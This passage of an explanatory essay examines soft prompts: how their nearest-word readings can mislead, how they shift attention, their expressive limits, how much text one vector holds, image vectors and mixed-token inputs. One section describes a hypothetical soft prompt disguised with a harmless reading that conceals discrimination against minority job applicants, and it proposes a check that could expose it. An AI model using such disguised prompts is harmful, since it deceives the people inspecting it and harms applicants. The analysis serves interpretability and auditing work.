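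The results below are averages over the 62 texts, with three runs per text. Word overlap is the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of the target's words that appear in the reading and the share of the reading's words that appear in the target.

| Task | Accuracy without distance term (%) | Accuracy with distance term (%) | Overlap of reading and target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
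| SST-5 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AG News | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subj | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

On four of the five tasks, the prompts' nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94%, which usually means that at most one word differed, and the prompts lost no more than about 2% of their accuracy in relative terms. On the fifth task, TREC, the overlap was 86% and the loss was 2.3%. Khashabi and colleagues suspect that effective prompts for TREC are hard to learn in any case. One prompt sorted news with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words exactly matched an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another prompt graded film reviews, and its nearest words read as a line of C++ code.

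In one SST-5 example, the target sentence ended in "passive sheep" and the reading in "terrible sheep". The prompt with the "terrible" reading graded reviews more accurately than the one that matched the sentence perfectly, at 53.6% against 51.2%. "Terrible" is one of the five answer labels in SST-5, so even here a trace of the task appeared in the nearest words where the distance term allowed a mismatch. Other mismatches, such as "GoPro" for "sheep", look like noise.

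The overlap depended heavily on the prompt's length. With only four vectors, it fell below 60%, which casts doubt on the claim that the hypothesis holds at every length. With 14 or more, it was close to 100%, with little loss of accuracy. Larger models lost less accuracy. On SST-2, with the overlap held above 98%, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion).

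Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five correct descriptions of each task and trained soft prompts so that their nearest words would give those descriptions. If the words near a soft prompt helped it work, these prompts should have lost less accuracy than the ones disguised as irrelevant text. They lost 1.6% on average, compared with 1.4% for the irrelevant texts. Khashabi and colleagues take this as further evidence that soft prompts "don't relate to the task being solved". But the test could hardly have shown a benefit from correct descriptions, because the irrelevant texts lowered accuracy by only 1.4%, which left almost no room to do better.

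### Why so much fits near one word

Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons for what they found. First, the projection is many-to-one, so each text corresponds to a whole region of soft prompts. Second, the prompts in a region do not all have roughly the same effect, because a deep network can turn small differences at its input into large differences at its output. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, so every layer can amplify the remainder $r$.

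Many shifts too small to change the nearest word can add up to a large effect on the loss, which helps explain the second reason. If we shift each of the soft prompt's $N$ numbers by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the loss, the loss falls by approximately $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt. The prompt moves a distance of only $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. A prompt of 14 vectors for GPT-2 Large has 17,920 numbers, so the sum has 17,920 terms while the distance is about $134\,\varepsilon$.

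This account also fits the finding that prompts are easier to disguise when they are longer or the model is larger, but here part of the effect comes from the number of coordinates. Khashabi and colleagues attribute the effect of model size to depth. The larger GPT-2 models are both deeper and wider than the smaller ones, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) later tested the idea on image models, with a hard limit in place of a penalty. They trained 4,800 single-word embeddings so that three models, including the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 2.1, would generate, detect or classify 40 kinds of object. Each embedding started at an existing word, such as "cat", and could move only a set fraction of the distance from that word to its nearest neighbour. Performance stopped improving once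 the limit reached half that distance. By the argument about discs above, the nearest word cannot change up to that point. The nearest word to one embedding was "cat", but the embedding produced pictures of a vase. Starting from the right word gave no advantage over starting from an unrelated one.

To see how such an embedding takes effect, Trabucco and colleagues trained one near "strawberry" to produce sombreros. They then stopped the text encoder, the part of Stable Diffusion that processes the prompt, after different numbers of layers. With only the early layers the system drew strawberries, and with all 24 it drew a sombrero. The nearest word therefore matched the early stages of processing but not the final image.

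### What ordinary training does

The waywardness experiments show that gradient descent can find misleading soft prompts, but not that ordinary training produces them. Khashabi and colleagues chose an unrelated text, started training from it and penalized every move away from it, which someone who only wanted a good review classifier would not do. Later papers tend to blur this distinction. For instance, Kongsomjit and colleagues cite the study as having shown that nearest-word readings "are often misleading", but deliberately constructed prompts can't show how often this happens.

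The models are also old and small by present standards. Trabucco and colleagues extended the result to other kinds of model, but their text encoders are small too, and none of their models is a chat model. No one seems to have published the same test on a chat model from 2025 or 2026. The trend with size suggests that larger models would be more susceptible to the effect, though it rests on four GPT-2 models and one task.

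Ordinary soft prompts may instead be hard to read because they lie far from all words. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language. They conclude that comparing soft prompts directly with text may mislead. A prompt in such a region is far from even its nearest word, so its remainder $r$ is large, whereas a disguised prompt has a small $r$ with a large effect.

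The words nearest to a soft prompt can reveal little about what it does. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a researcher's web page, describes a small demonstration in which four vectors were trained to make Gemma 3 4B behave as it does when told "Be concise." The vectors closed 97% of the KL gap, but their nearest words were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean that mean "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became", all with a cosine similarity of about 0.09.

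That number is about what chance would give. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2560}$, or about 0.02. Gemma 3 has roughly 262,000 tokens, and the highest of that many random cosines is about 0.09. The estimate is rough because real embeddings are not spread evenly in all directions, but it suggests that these four words carry no information about the prompt, even though no one had trained it to hide anything. But this is only one prompt, and the clusters that Lester and colleagues found are clearly not due to chance.

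The two results are compatible if a soft prompt's position depends on how it was trained. Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024), in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, trained prompts of 20 vectors for Llama 3.2 1B, varying the kind of random starting point and the step size. Some combinations left the trained vectors among the token embeddings, while others left them far away. The distant prompts took longer to train but reached the same quality. Most of this evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, where groups of vectors can overlap even if they are far apart in the full embedding space. Still, if prompts that work equally well can end up in different places, the nearest words depend partly on where training began, and a reader cannot separate that influence from what the prompt learned.

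Even a perfect projection may not explain what a prompt does. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for ordinary text prompts that are unrelated to a task but still improve a model's performance on it. On seven benchmarks and four models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, these prompts did about as well as standard prompting methods, and sometimes better. Nearest-word projection would recover them exactly, because they are made of real tokens, but the words would still not describe their effect.

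### A harmless reading for a harmful prompt

The difference between soft prompts built to mislead and those from ordinary training matters little when checking a stranger's prompt, because the stranger can choose the starting text and add the distance term. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants by qualifications. The prompt also marks down members of a minority, whether by design or by accident. To reassure customers, the company shows the nearest words, which describe a fair ranking. Customers who try the prompt on a few applications may notice nothing if none of the applicants belongs to that minority.

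The prompts Khashabi and colleagues built did harmless tasks under irrelevant descriptions, and anyone who tried one would soon notice the mismatch. The mismatch in the hiring example would be harder to notice because the description is correct for most applicants and wrong for only a few. No experiment described here tests whether training can produce such a prompt, but the geometry of the projection doesn't rule it out.

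Measuring the distance between the vectors and the words, which Patel and colleagues propose as one measure of how faithful a reading is, would not expose a disguised prompt, because its training minimized that distance. A better check is to run the nearest words as an ordinary prompt and compare the rankings with those from the vectors. In the hiring example, this would expose the problem only if the test included applicants from the affected group. If the text ranks applicants as well as the vectors do, the customer can simply use the text instead. If it ranks them worse, the vectors do something that the words leave out and the company has not yet explained.

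## How can a model use a vector that is not a word?

The words nearest to a soft prompt usually fail to reproduce its effect, so the model must be using the difference between each vector and its nearest word's vector. It can do this because a layer multiplies its input by matrices and applies smooth functions to the result, and both operations work on any vector of the right width.

Even with ordinary text, only the first layer receives word embeddings. Each layer adds its output to the vector that came in, so from the second layer on, the model works with sums that match no row of the embedding matrix. Models such as Llama also rescale each vector to a standard length before the main computations of a layer, which keeps an unusually long soft prompt vector from producing extreme numbers there. Training still has to find vectors that help with the task, and these vectors affect the rest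 of the text only through attention.

### What soft positions do to attention

From the vector at each position, an attention layer computes three others, called the query, the key and the value. At a later position with query $q$, the layer gives each position $j$ up to that point the weight

$$w_j=\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $k_j$ is the key at position $j$ and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The output is the average of the values $v_j$, weighted by $w_j$. A layer runs several of these computations side by side, each called a head, and what follows holds for every head.

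Without a soft prompt, only the text positions $C$ contribute, and the output is

$$o=\frac{\sum_{j\in C}w_j v_j}{W_C},\qquad W_C=\sum_{j\in C}w_j$$

A soft prompt $P$ adds terms to both the numerator and the denominator:

$$o'=\frac{\sum_{j\in C}w_j v_j+\sum_{i\in P}w_i v_i}{W_C+W_P},\qquad W_P=\sum_{i\in P}w_i$$

Let $a=W_P/(W_C+W_P)$ be the share of attention that the soft positions attract, and let $u=\sum_{i\in P}w_i v_i/W_P$ be the weighted average of their values. Then

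$$o'=(1-a)\,o+a\,u$$

The new output lies on the line between the old output and $u$, and $a$ determines how far along. Suppose the text is "good film" and the soft prompt has two vectors:

| Position | $w$ | Value | Share without soft prompt | Share with soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | (4, 0) | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| film | 1 | (0, 4) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| soft vector 1 | 3 | (−2, 6) | – | 0.375 |
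| soft vector 2 | 1 | (2, 2) | – | 0.125 |

The old output is (3, 1). The soft positions receive half the attention, so $a=0.5$, and the average of their values is $u=(-1,5)$. The new output is $0.5\,(3,1)+0.5\,(-1,5)=(1,3)$. "Good" still gets three times as much attention as "film", but each gets half as much as before. At another position, with a different query, the soft vectors might have a total weight of 1 against 4 for the text, so $a$ would be 0.2 and the output would change much less. The same soft prompt can therefore affect some words strongly and others hardly at all.

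The formula compares two runs in which the text has the same queries, keys and values. This condition holds in the first layer of Llama or Gemma, where attention scores depend on the distance between positions. In GPT-2, a soft prompt also moves the text to later positions, which changes the text's input vectors.

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) used this split to compare trained prefixes with adapters, which are small layers inserted into the model. The second part, $a\,u$, has the form of a small two-layer network applied to the query, with the keys of the soft positions as its first layer of weights and their values as its second. *HyperPELT* (2022) concludes that one can approximately treat the prefix vectors as weights of the model. So a soft prompt affects the text after it in much the same way as a few added weights would, even though it enters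 as input.

These added weights can make the output nonlinear, rather than only shift it by a constant. A head with only one text position gives that position all its attention, so its output is a linear function of the vector there, plus a constant. Once a soft vector is present, $a$ also depends on the text vector. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that a suitable prefix then makes the output nonlinear, except in special cases, such as when the query and the text position's attention score are both the same for every input.

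A written instruction divides attention in the same way, but the keys and values it can supply are more limited. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a token can supply one of 128,256 combinations, while a soft vector can supply any combination from a continuous range.

### What a soft prompt can and cannot change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, use this formula to derive limits on prefix-tuning, a method that trains separate vectors for every layer instead of only at the input. Any soft prompt can be rewritten as such a prefix by copying the model's activations at the soft positions, so these limits also apply to soft prompts. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) had already ranked text prompts as the least expressive method, followed by trained input vectors and then prefixes. In its tests, performance dropped significantly when only the input vectors were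 trainable.

The main limit applies within a single layer, where a prefix can reduce the attention that the text positions receive but cannot change how the rest is divided among them. With one soft vector, $u$ is always the same, so the prefix can only move the output towards one fixed point. With $n$ vectors, $u$ can vary within a space of at most $n$ dimensions. Retraining the weights has neither restriction. Petrov and colleagues confirmed the pattern in the first layer of Meta's original LLaMA model. They also found that longer prefixes made little use of the extra dimensions, because attention was split among the prefix positions in nearly the same proportions for every input.

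The next layer receives changed vectors, however, so its attention can change too. Take one soft vector, and let $t_i$ be the first layer's output at text position $i$ without it. Leaving out everything in the network except attention, the second layer scores a pair of positions by $t_i^\top H t_j$, where the matrix $H$ combines the query and key matrices. The soft vector replaces each $t_i$ by $(1-a_i)t_i+a_i u$, and the score becomes

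$$(1-a_i)(1-a_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j+a_i(1-a_j)\,u^\top H t_j+(1-a_i)a_j\,t_i^\top H u+a_i a_j\,u^\top H u$$

The second term depends on what position $j$ contains. If $H$ gives $u$ a high score with vectors that represent negation, the second layer will attend more to words such as "not". From the second layer on, a soft prompt can therefore redirect attention among the words of a question, but it cannot change $H$, which determines how the contents of two text positions jointly affect the score.

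Petrov and colleagues tested how these limits affect very small models. They trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. When they instead trained a one-vector prefix, the model scored 0%, because the head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first and the prefix could not reverse this.

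They then trained a one-layer model with four heads on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A single trained vector raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a one-layer model a prefix is the same as a soft prompt, so this result also applies to soft prompts. The attention outputs formed a separate cluster for each task when the vector was present, but showed no relation to the task without it. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the layer works on all four tasks in parallel and that the vector selects which result the rest of the network uses.

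A prefix could also combine skills. In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of 12 vectors reached 93% accuracy on sorting the digits and then adding one to each. But it reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which turns 3, 0, 0, 1 into 1, 2, 2, 1. A small update to the weights, with the same number of trainable parameters as the prefix, reached 92% on this counting task, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few parameters.

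Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar limit from probability theory. They treat a trained network as a Bayesian predictor that uses its prompt as evidence about which pattern from its training applies. For example, a predictor trained only on tosses of biased coins can learn from a prompt that this coin usually lands heads. But no sequence of tosses will make it predict strict alternation between heads and tails, because its predictions don't depend on the order of the tosses. Some targets therefore require changes to the weights. This reasoning applies most directly to prompts made of real observations. A soft prompt need not resemble anything in the training data, so it may produce activations that no real observations would.

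If soft prompts mostly select and combine skills that a model already has, a short text might name the same skill, which is encouraging for translation. But a large language model has far more skills than these toy models. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied simple problems and leave open how far the limits apply to large models. The NeurIPS abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* calls soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full retraining, but the April 2024 version softens this main claim to "potentially less expressive".

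### One free vector against one token

Petrov and colleagues also compare how many outputs a single free vector and a single token can elicit. If a model always picks the most probable next token, its first token determines everything that follows. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, varying the first token can therefore produce at most $V$ different outputs, however long they are. There are $V^N$ possible outputs of $N$ tokens. Their first theorem shows that, for any $V$ and $N$, there is a transformer that produces every one of them when given the right vector at the first position:

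$$s=\left(\frac{Y_1-1}{V},\dots,\frac{Y_N-1}{V}\right)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the $i$-th output token's position in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the vector (0.3, 0, 0.7) makes this transformer produce token 4, then token 1, then token 8. At each step the network extracts one coordinate and converts it into a token. A freely chosen vector can produce any of the 1,000 possible three-token outputs, but a single ordinary token can produce only ten of them, because there are ten tokens to choose from.

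The second theorem adds a user who supplies one token as a question and gets one token back as the answer. There are $V^V$ possible rules for assigning an answer to each question. For any $V$, Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single free vector can select any of these rules. The vector is a lookup table with one entry per question. With ten tokens, it can select any of ten billion rules, while an ordinary token in the same place can select at most ten.

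The theorems compare one vector with one token, so they don't show that a soft prompt can do something no text can. There are $V^N$ possible texts of $N$ tokens, enough to give each output its own prompt. In practice, the advantage of one free vector may be much smaller than in the theorems. Petrov and colleagues placed each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens at the start and got 24,426 different completions. By varying one free vector instead, they found 46,812 different outputs of ten tokens. They did not search exhaustively, so 46,812 is a lower bound.

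Text prompts can be too short or too long, according to *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Prompts much shorter than the answer cannot elicit every possible answer, because there are fewer such prompts than answers. For any given transformer, once the prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, replacing the question with another of the same length and last token barely changes the probability of the answer. The attention formula makes this plausible, because if no position can have an extremely high or low weight, a very long prompt pushes $a$ close to 1 and leaves little attention for the question.

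Yu and colleagues also prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers from text prompts whose length grows only polynomially with that of the answers. They contrast this with proofs that soft prompts can make a transformer memorize any finite dataset, but note that those proofs allow changes to the embedding layer. If the length of the answers has a fixed limit, they can construct a transformer that gives any set of answers, given the right text prompt. The comparison therefore favours soft prompts, but it doesn't prove that a particular trained model can do more with vectors than with text.

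All these constructions choose the transformer's weights to suit the proof. In a later paper, Petrov and colleagues showed that, with suitable weights, a prefix can make a transformer approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes that the result requires only one attention head, but comes without experiments and does not imply that training would find the prefix. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) similarly criticizes such proofs for using artificial transformers with weights designed to make prompt tuning work.

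*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) uses a transformer with random, untrained weights instead of designed ones. For any function in a broad class of continuous functions, some soft prompt almost surely makes this transformer approximate the function, and longer prompts allow a closer approximation. The random weights contain no information about the function, so the soft prompt must supply everything specific to it. Soft prompts can therefore, in principle, do more than select an existing skill. But the result concerns numerical functions and does not directly show whether 20 vectors could teach a language model a new skill.

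### How much one vector can carry

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text a single vector can hold in real models. The researchers kept the model frozen and trained a separate vector for each text, so that the model would reproduce the text when the vector came first. This is prompt tuning with a single passage as the dataset. The texts were passages from old books, fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, and random sequences drawn from a list of 100,000 words. For each kind of text, the researchers looked for the greatest length at which the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly.

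Part of a natural text is easy to predict without any help from the vector. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured the information gain, the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about the text:

$$-\sum_i\log_2 p_\theta(t_i\mid t_{<i})\;+\;\sum_i\log_2 p_\theta(t_i\mid m,\,t_{<i})$$

where $t_i$ are the tokens of the text and $m$ is the trained vector.

| Model | Longest book passage (tokens) | Longest random text (tokens) | Gain on books (bits) | Gain on random text (bits) |
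|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The Llama models reproduced much shorter passages of random text than of books, but the information gain was nearly the same. A vector seems to supply a roughly fixed number of bits, so it can encode a longer passage when the model can already predict much of the text. The results were almost the same for the fan fiction, which was too recent to be in the models' training data, so memorization does not explain them. Models could reproduce more text from more vectors, and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16. Mamba 1.4B, a language model that updates a running state as it processes each token instead of using attention, reproduced 512 tokens from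 one vector, so the ability does not depend on attention.

The 4,866 bits for Llama 3.1 8B are only about 7% of the 65,536 bits that one of its input vectors can store. The random texts show that the vector has to determine the individual words, not just a topic or style, because nearly 800 tokens of random words have no topic.

A model could pass the 99% threshold and still fail to reproduce the text on its own, because the test gave it the correct earlier tokens at every step, whatever it had predicted. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the models generate the text on their own instead. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B predicted 99.1% of the tokens correctly when given the correct earlier ones, but only 0.4% when it had to continue from its own output. The few errors fell on the first two tokens, and when the model generated alone, everything after them went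 wrong. In another test, with texts of 1,568 tokens and 99.96% accuracy, the model reproduced an average of 40% on its own. The results varied so widely that most texts must have come out either almost complete or almost entirely wrong.

Tarasov and colleagues fixed this by training the vector on the first token until the model reproduced it, then on the first two, and so on, stopping when the model could no longer reproduce every token. With this method, one vector made Llama 3.1 8B generate an average of 1,438 tokens without error, which supports the original claim about capacity under a stricter test. Restricting the vector to fewer dimensions during training raised the average to 1,697.

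How much text a model can recover from a vector also depends on how many layers process it. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3 8B down to its first few layers, briefly retrained each shortened model to repair the damage, and repeated the test. One layer could recover 119 tokens from a vector, eight layers 625, and the full 36-layer model 774. They suggest the network's width stores the information and its depth unpacks it.

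A vector that makes the model repeat a text perfectly is still a poor substitute for the text. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the best of four endings for a short passage. Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.9% with the passage alone, but only 40.8% when a vector trained to reproduce the passage was added before it. With the vector, the model also produced no valid answers on a test that required it to write them out. A random vector in the same place did almost no harm, so the damage came from what training had put into the vector.

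In some layers, this vector received 20 to 60% of the attention. Tarasov and colleagues found that blocking attention to it in any one of the late layers where its share was highest changed little. Blocking it in the first several layers returned the HellaSwag score to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. So a large share $a$ does not prove a large effect on the output. These vectors contain a lot of specific information in a form the model can recite but not use for other purposes.

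### Images as input vectors

Work with images shows that a model can also use such information. Researchers have fed images to frozen language models since at least 2021. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) classes one such method, by Tsimpoukelli and colleagues, as a soft prompt that depends on the input, because the vectors represent the current image instead of a task. Later work, including that of Merullo and colleagues in 2023, showed that a small trained network or even a single matrix can convert the patch vectors from a vision encoder (a network trained on images) to the language model's width.

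*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) trained such connections between three language models (OLMo 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B) and three vision encoders, adjusting only the small network in between. The training data were images with detailed captions. A model that grades captions from 1 to 10 gave these systems an average of 6.0, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL 7B, a commercial-style system which was trained more extensively. The frozen language models could therefore use the vectors to describe images reasonably well.

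In the cramming experiments, Kuratov and colleagues ran a separate optimization for every text, whereas the connecting network learns one conversion and applies it to new images. It cannot fit each vector to an answer known in advance, so the vectors must represent image content in a systematic way that the language model can process.

Krojer and colleagues then asked what these vectors resemble inside the language model. They tried nearest-word projection and the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into next-token scores, as the model does after its last layer. Their own method compares each vector with the activations of words in context. To collect these, they ran about three million image captions through the language model and stored the activations from eight of its layers. For example, a patch that shows part of a tower might match the word "clocks" in the caption "stone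 tower with gold clocks".

GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five closest words fitted the patch or something else in the image. This test is generous, since one fitting word out of five is enough and captions mostly mention visible things. Across 15 systems, including six that other groups had released, the new method passed this test for 68% of patches, nearest-word projection for 32% and the logit lens for 24%. At the input, nearest-word projection did much better on OLMo than on Qwen2, where it worked for less than 20% of patches. The new method passed for 86% of patches in Molmo 7B, but for only about a third in two larger systems.

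At the input, the image vectors were already closer to activations from the middle of the network, often from layer 8 or 16, than to word embeddings, and they changed little on the way there. Krojer and colleagues call this the mid-layer leap. It fits the way layers add to the vectors they receive. The early layers turn an isolated word's embedding into a representation of what the word means in its sentence, and an image vector can enter with a comparable representation already in place. The pattern appeared even with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without any text. Replacing the connecting network with a single matrix did not substantially change how many image patches the method could interpret.

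This is another reason nearest-word projection can fail on inputs that the model processes well. The projection compares these inputs with isolated words, but their closest counterparts may be representations of words in context, in deeper layers of the network. Krojer and colleagues suggest applying their method to soft prompts, but soft prompts may not behave the same way, because training on a single task may not produce a systematic code.

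The image and cramming experiments show that a frozen language model can extract detailed information from vectors that no text produces. They do not show that the model treats such a vector as it would a word with the same content. Krojer and colleagues measured resemblance but did not test whether the words they found for a patch predict how it affects the model's output.

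## Do such vectors have a meaning for the model, or only an effect on it?

A frozen language model can describe a picture from vectors that match no word, so those vectors seem to mean something to it. A vector trained to make the model recite a passage seems to mean much less, because the model can do little with it except recite. A soft prompt could resemble either case. It may work much as words do, or it may only push the network into unusual states that lead to the output the prompt was trained to produce.

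### What would count as meaning

Words, too, influence a model only by changing its activations and next-token probabilities, so the dispute is about what kind of effect an input has. On the first view, an input means something to a model if it combines with other inputs, works across different questions, and changes the answers in a systematic way. The word "brief" meets these conditions because it shortens answers about both cooking and tax law, and still works when the user also asks for French. Changing it to "not too brief" gives a longer answer.

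Suppose 20 vectors are trained to shorten answers to everyday questions. They might mean something like "brief", or they might just raise the probability of the marker that ends a reply after about 90 words. If they mean "brief", they should also shorten the explanation of a computer program, and a prompt halfway between them and a neutral one should give answers of middling length. If they only make the end marker more likely, the answers to the training questions would look the same, but a requested program would stop in the middle of a line. Good results on the trained task therefore can't show which explanation is right. The evidence has to come from new questions and new combinations, or from activations inside the network.

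An input can have a meaning in this sense even if no text produces the same activations, because its meaning depends on what the model does with it. The steered activations that Mishra and colleagues studied almost surely match no text, but they made a model's career advice recognizably ruthless.

### A mixture of apples and bananas

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, tested inputs that lie between two words. They replaced a word in a question with a weighted average of two embeddings and moved the weight $\alpha$ from 0 to 1:

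$$x(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,E[\text{apples}]+\alpha\,E[\text{bananas}]$$

They used six open models: Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 Medium, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

The answers of Llama 3 and the other models to "Are ___ red?" moved smoothly from "yes" to "no" as $\alpha$ grew. Llama 3 answered "yes" at every point when asked whether the mixture is a fruit. When completing "The most common colour for ___ is", Llama 3, Gemma 7B and Mistral gave "green" between the red of apples and the yellow of bananas, and Gemma 2 partly did. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models contain knowledge of a fruit between apples and bananas whose colour is neither red nor yellow. A mixture of "cats" and "dogs" was likewise identified as an animal throughout, while the answer to whether it meows depended on $\alpha$.

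The smooth change from "yes" to "no" is weak evidence of meaning, because a transformer is a continuous function and its output probabilities cannot jump. It is more telling that the same vector received compatible answers to several questions. But the model may simply be answering as though the word could be either "apples" or "bananas". *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives this idea an exact form, for language models that fill in many positions at once. If a mixture contains tokens $v_i$ with weights $\pi_i$, the prediction to compare it with is the average of the predictions for each token separately:

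$$p_{\text{add}}=\sum_i \pi_i\,p_\theta(\,\cdot\mid v_i)$$

This average can produce "green" without any in-between fruit. Suppose a model completes the colour sentence for apples with "red" 55% of the time and "green" 35%, and for bananas with "yellow" 60% and "green" 30%. Halfway between, the average gives 27.5% for "red", 30% for "yellow" and 32.5% for "green", which ranks first because both fruits share it.

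An average of this kind always keeps the probability of an answer within the range set by the two words. Marro and colleagues looked for probabilities outside that range, using 50 pairs of objects and four yes/no questions per pair: one about a property both objects have, two about properties only one of them has, and one about a property neither has. In about 21% of the 712 usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" left the range by at least 0.05 at some point between the two words. The share was 10% for Gemma 2 and 32% for Llama 3. So averaging does not explain all the results, although it is compatible with most of them. But leaving the range does not show that the mixture has a meaning of its own, since a vector that merely disturbed the network could have the same effect. A better test would be whether the departures agree across differently worded questions.

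The answers also changed fairly abruptly. On average, the steepest change was about six times as fast as an even change along the whole path would be. This suggests that one word or the other largely determined the answer over most of the path.

When told to repeat the word, the models produced only tokens related to apples and bananas. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the mixture corresponds to no third word. If so, the models can answer questions about the mixture but cannot name it. However, a model that treated the mixture as "apples or bananas" would respond in the same way.

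These inputs may also be easier for a model to handle than a trained soft prompt. Each is the average of two related words' embeddings, placed in an ordinary sentence, while trained vectors often lie far from the embedding of any word.

### Counting shortened words

Marro and colleagues also varied how long a token lasts. They multiplied each token's attention weight $w_j$ by a duration $d_j$ and moved the positions closer together to match:

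$$o=\frac{\sum_j d_j\,w_j\,v_j}{\sum_j d_j\,w_j}$$

When every duration is 1, this is ordinary attention. They gave Llama 3 the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits the sentence mentions. As they shortened the four durations, the most probable answer went from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1.

Across 200 such counting tasks, a model that kept to one answer would have covered 26% of the possible counts. The six models covered 74% on average, from 47% for Mistral to 92% for Llama 2. The effect also appeared with whole sentences, such as a list of things Alice buys at a shop. In sums, shortening the "13" in 24 + 13 changed the first digit of the answer from 3 to 2, as if the model were adding a one-digit number. In five of the models, such a shift occurred in at least 92% of the sums whose first digit they normally got right. In Llama 3 it occurred in only 29%, probably because its tokenizer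 treats "13" as a single token, which has no separate digits to shorten.

Marro and colleagues conclude that language models have a notion of half a token, which people lack, but the formula allows a simpler explanation. In the first layer, ignoring positions, four identical tokens of half duration add $4\times\tfrac12\,wv=2wv$ to the numerator and $2w$ to the denominator, the same as two whole tokens. The model therefore receives something close to "apple apple" and needs no concept of half a word to answer 2. The models do respond in an orderly way to inputs that were absent from training, but these inputs are more similar to familiar ones than they appear.

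But when Marro and colleagues shifted all positions by up to ten and left the durations alone, the outputs hardly changed.

### Mixtures as steps of reasoning

Soft Thinking makes practical use of mixtures by feeding back to the model an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Its supporters hope this lets the model pursue several lines of reasoning at once. If it does, a mixture would have a systematic role that no single word can play.

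Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that models mostly follow the strongest component of the mixture. They first compared average accuracy on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming:

| Model | Tokens sampled at random (%) | Most probable token each time (%) | Mixtures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 72.1 |
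| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

Mixtures did worse than random sampling in all three models. Averaged over the models, they did about as well as always choosing the most probable token.

Wu and colleagues then examined nearly a million reasoning steps in QwQ-32B. They ran each step with the whole mixture, with only its most probable token, and with only its second most probable token. The mixture's predictions were nearly identical to the top token's and often almost as different as possible from the second token's.

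*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) attributes this to the mixtures being nearly single tokens. In QwQ-32B, their weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a blend of 95% one token and 5% another. Replacing a mixture with its top token barely changed the activations, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals. When the weights were more evenly split, it was typically between prepositions or punctuation marks, such as "(" and "{", rather than between different lines of reasoning.

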